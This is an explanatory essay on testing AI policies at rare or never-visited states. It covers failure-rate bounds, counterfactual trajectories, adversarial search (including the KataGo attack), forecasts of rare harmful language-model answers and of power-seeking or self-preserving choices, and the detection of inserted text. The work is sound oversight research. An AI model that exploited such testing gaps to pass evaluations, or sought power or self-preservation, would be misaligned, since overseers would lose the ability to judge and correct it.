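Most tests of a learned policy need no constructed history. The policy plays from the usual start, and a tester records what happens. Such tests can miss a state simply because it is rare. If play reaches a state once in a million episodes, the chance that 10,000 test episodes include it at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx0.00995,$$

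or about 1%.

A policy that has never failed in testing can also still fail later. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This chance falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ episodes without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This bound is 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 episodes without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million such episodes.

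Uesato, Kumar and colleagues ran into this limit with a simulated humanoid robot in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's entire training had used. They also imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car was worth releasing.

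The bound applies to the overall failure rate, so it barely constrains behaviour in a particular rare state. A policy that always fails at a one-in-a-million state could easily pass 10,000 episodes.

If a policy's own strategy excludes a state, a tester will never see that state by running episodes, whatever the opponents do. A softmax policy excludes no state completely, but if reaching a state takes three choices that the policy makes only once in a thousand times each, a tester needs about 3 billion episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it, even if all the other players act to reach it.

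### Matching the states to the purpose

Whether these gaps matter depends on what the overseer wants to know. The examples below come from Reny's original game when player 1 stops:

| Question | States to inspect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the policy do in ordinary play? | On path | Player 1's first move |
| Can other agents make it fail? | All those its own strategy allows | Player 2's move, if player 2 is under test |
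| What does it do after a handover, an error or a restart? | Excluded states too | Player 1's second move |
| How will other agents respond to it? | Any state whose expected outcome affects their choices | Player 1's second move, as player 2 imagines it |

Other agents can lead a policy only to states that its own strategy allows, but those states can be far from ordinary play. Examples are the positions where KataGo lost ring-shaped groups of stones and the unrecorded state where Tang and colleagues' mediator went wrong.

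To predict how other agents will respond to a policy, an overseer needs to know what they expect it to do, or at least to query their policies at the states where they move. For example, an overseer can query player 1's network and find that t is 1, but player 2 will still stop if it expects t to be below 1/3.

### The case for testing only reached states

There are far too many hypothetical states to test them all on a limited budget. A player who makes 20 successive two-way choices and remembers them all has 1,048,575 possible decision points, and a fixed plan visits only 20 of them. A language model accepts almost any text, so nobody could list its excluded states. Behaviour at an excluded state also has no effect on the policy's expected value at the start.

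Searching for failures can also mislead an overseer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the search may find cases too rare ever to come up in practice, and may miss others if it covers the wrong places.

The argument about value is correct for the game as written, but that game may leave out handovers. Suppose we add a chance move at the start of Reny's game that puts player 1 directly at its second move in one game out of 100. Player 1's expected payoff then includes a term of 0.03t, so choosing D1′ at that move lowers its expected payoff by 0.03 per game. Chance can now bring player 1 to its second move whatever it plans, so its strategy no longer excludes that state. Whether a state counts as excluded therefore depends on which events the game's description includes.

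An overseer can't test every state, but can sensibly rank them by multiplying the chance that something puts the policy in a state by the damage it could do there. If a policy would reach a state by itself once in a million episodes, but operators restart it there once in 10,000, about 99% of its visits to that state come from restarts. Most hypothetical states can go to the bottom of the list because nothing like a restart puts the policy in them.

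On a limited budget, some of these tests may be more useful than more episodes of ordinary play. Going from 10,000 episodes without a failure to 20,000 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 3 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. A policy that fails after 82% of handovers, the average for Lan and colleagues' PPO humanoids, would fail at least one of three independent handover tests more than 99% of the time. So it seems reasonable to test ordinary play first, then states that other agents could bring about, and then excluded states that a known kind of handover or restart would produce. The hardest part is estimating how often those events will happen in a new deployment.

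### Starting episodes from chosen states

The most direct method is to put the policy in a state and let it continue. This works for excluded states too, provided the tester chooses states from which success is still possible, as Lan and colleagues did.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar method for a different reason. It tests base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, so they may not start a task when given its description. The evaluation therefore copies the first few steps from an instruction-tuned model's run and lets the base model continue. Those steps might show how a software project's files are organized, but the researchers check that they don't reveal the solution.

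Every model receives the same opening steps, which makes their results easier to compare. An overseer who compares models after a handover could also start them all from the same steps. But one model might have written those steps itself while another almost never would, so some of the difference in their results may come from how familiar the opening is to each model.

A constructed state is most realistic when it comes from a record of a real handover. If testers write the history themselves, the model may notice that it was made up. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues recommend measuring how often a model detects inserted text separately from how often it changes the course set by that text. Warning models about possible insertions raised both rates, but it also led them to deny writing text that nobody had changed. A tester should therefore let the model continue before asking it who wrote the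 earlier turns.

### Letting another policy lead the way

In a simulator, it is easy to create a state that could never occur, such as a robot halfway through a wall. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoid this by having a second policy lead the agent to unfamiliar states:

1. The agent runs as usual and pauses at a random point.
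2. An exploration policy takes over for a fixed number of steps and heads for places the agent seldom visits.
3. The agent takes control again and continues to the end.
4. People watch videos of what it does.

The exploration policy can make choices that the agent never would, so the method covers excluded states. But it uses only the agent's normal actions, so the method can't show what happens in states that are unreachable in the training environment. An agent that remembers its past may also detect that it didn't choose the recent moves, as a language model may detect that it didn't write a prefill.

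Frost and colleagues tested the method with online workers, using an agent that moved through four connected rooms. The agent usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained and failed when it started in another. Each participant watched ten videos. In one task, they saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and picked what it really did next from three options, one of which showed a policy that always succeeded. In the other task, they predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given position.

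| Videos that participants watched | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary runs | 4% | 63% |
| Ordinary runs with the agent's most confident decisions | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from counterfactual states | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give 33% in the first task, so people who watched counterfactual runs did little better than chance. More strikingly, ordinary runs badly misled the people who watched them. Frost and colleagues observed informally that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. An overseer who sees only successful trajectories could easily make the same mistake.

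The study had only ten participants per group in the first task, and the differences in the second task weren't statistically significant. The researchers also wrote the exploration policy by hand to reach every part of a very simple environment. In a larger environment, the policy would have to learn where to go.

### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues looked for starting conditions that make an agent fail, such as a difficult track for a simulated car. Failures of the finished agent were too rare to learn from, so they trained a network on records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. The network predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. Their algorithm then draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

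The same predictor can help estimate the overall failure rate through importance sampling. The algorithm tests risky conditions more often than they normally occur, then corrects for this. If a condition comes up ten times as often in the tests as in ordinary use, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
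| First failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first-failure figures are medians over five agents, and the failure-rate figures are for 95% reliability. On the humanoid, the predictor reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

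Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing between them. They used the predictor to select a version more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. A simpler search, which retried conditions that had caused failures in training, never found a failure in one of the humanoid agents, because the agent had learned to handle those cases. If the predictor underestimated how likely some kind of failure was, that kind would be tested too rarely, and the estimated failure rate would often be too low.

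The search covers only allowed states. It draws starting conditions from the distribution the agent trained on, and the agent makes every move after that. This makes the states realistic, but a low failure rate is not evidence that the agent copes with handovers.

The attack on KataGo was the same kind of search, through an opponent's moves, and it used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note that an attack gives only a lower bound on how much the best possible opponent could gain, and that Go is far too large for anyone to compute the exact amount. A failed search therefore doesn't establish that the policy is safe, because a more thorough search might still find an attack.

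An adversary searching the states that the policy's own plan excludes would also have to choose some of the policy's earlier moves. The search is informative only if the adversary is limited to histories that a real handover could produce.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model that gives a safe answer to a request may still have a small chance of giving a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for a modest number of requests and use the highest values to predict the maximum among many more.

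Suppose p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They transform it into a score, ψ(n) = −ln(−ln p(n)), and assume that for large n

$$\psi(n)=c+d\ln n.$$

They estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in the test set. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, and under this formula each further tenfold increase in n divides it by 1.5 again. One request in 10,000 should then have a probability above about 0.002, and one in 100,000 above about 0.017. An overseer can therefore use a test of 1,000 requests to predict a problem that never occurred during the test.

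Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They mostly measured the probability that a model would write one specific harmful sentence, because calculating this takes little compute. Their forecasts of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

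They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions assigning the model different jobs and personalities, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing those options were off by 0.05 on average. Multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

All of this assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use, so attackers who adapt to the model could invalidate the forecast. Since the requests come from other people, the method covers allowed states but not conversations in which the model has already said something it never would say.

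Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the compute needed to measure the elicitation probability. To show why this matters, they asked five open models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but at least one of its 10,000 random samples was harmful for 74% of them. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer produces one a day on average.

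Their method applies importance sampling to the model's answers. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that refuses less often, collect k answers from it, and compute

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}h(x_j).$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model generate answer $x_j$, and h is 1 if a judging model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to generate a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

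This brings the model to states it would otherwise almost never reach, but the weights then remove nearly all of those states' influence on the estimate. A state that the original model would never reach gets a weight of zero, so the estimate covers only the risk that arises from the model's own choices.

Angell and colleagues sometimes let the unsafe model write just the opening and have the original model finish the answer, so these samples could also serve as handover tests. Suppose the original model would write a certain kind of opening once in a million times and then continue harmfully half the time. If the model works alone, the relevant figure is the weighted estimate of 5 in 10 million, but if something else may write the opening, it is the unweighted share of harmful continuations, which is 50%. Angell and colleagues report only weighted estimates, but the unweighted share can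 be calculated from the same samples.

They also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the risk. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of answering harmfully. The worst of 25 rewordings raised this to 1.5 in 1,000. Testing one state may therefore reveal very little about another that looks almost the same to a person.

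No one can check an estimate of 5 in a trillion with 10,000 ordinary samples, so estimates this small deserve much less trust than ones around 1 in 1,000. If the original model occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version hardly ever gives, the estimate will usually be too low. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered single questions, not long tasks.

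### Proving something about a whole set of states

Sampling and searching check one state at a time. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds at every state in a set. Suppose that at player 1's second move in Reny's game, its policy reads two sensor values, x and y, each between −1 and 1. Its score for A1′ exceeds its score for D1′ by 2 + 0.5x − y. The difference is smallest at x = −1 and y = 1, where it is 0.5. A softmax then gives A1′ a probability of at least

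$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{1+e^{0.5}}\approx0.62$$

for all of the infinitely many possible readings.

The proof doesn't depend on how play reaches these states, so it covers excluded states as easily as any others. The set may contain combinations of readings that no real sensor would produce. This doesn't matter if the proof succeeds, but if the proof fails, the cause may be a state that can't occur.

In a large network, rough bounds on each of the many layers can add up to a bound too loose to be useful. The right set of states is also hard to describe. Engineers can easily write down a range for each sensor, but nobody has a formula for every transcript in which an earlier agent damaged some research. Verification therefore seems better suited to controllers with a few well-understood inputs than to language models. A proof about the next action also doesn't cover the action's consequences unless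 it includes a model of the environment.

### Optimal behaviour can be unacceptable

Kreps and Wilson's requirement of sequential rationality makes a player choose what is best for it by its own payoffs, but an overseer may care about something else. Suppose the overseer forbids A1′ in Reny's game because it deletes records the overseer wants to keep. Player 1 still gets 3 from A1′ and nothing from D1′, so A1′ is its only sequentially rational choice, even though D1′ would satisfy the overseer.

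If a research agent's payoff depends only on finishing its current task, its optimal choice may be to continue work that someone else has sabotaged. Training it to act optimally in more states would only make it do this more reliably.

Checking whether behaviour is acceptable is simpler in one respect, because an overseer can do it without knowing the policy's payoffs or beliefs. Uesato and colleagues counted crashes and falls, and Angell and colleagues used a judge of harmful answers. But a robot that falls over after a handover may not have broken any rule, so an overseer needs to test for competence too.

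A developer can try to make the two standards agree by adding a penalty to the policy's payoffs. If player 1 loses 5 points for choosing A1′, that action is worth −2 to it, and D1′ becomes optimal. Player 2 should then expect D1′ and stop, so player 1 should stop at the start. With the penalty, both players get 2 instead of 3.

The penalty also makes the rule harder to check. Before, player 1 reached its second move in every game, so anyone watching could see what it did there. Now it plans to stop at the start, whether training has taught it to choose D1′ at the second move or has never corrected its preference for A1′. An overseer can find out which only by running a test that puts it at the second move.
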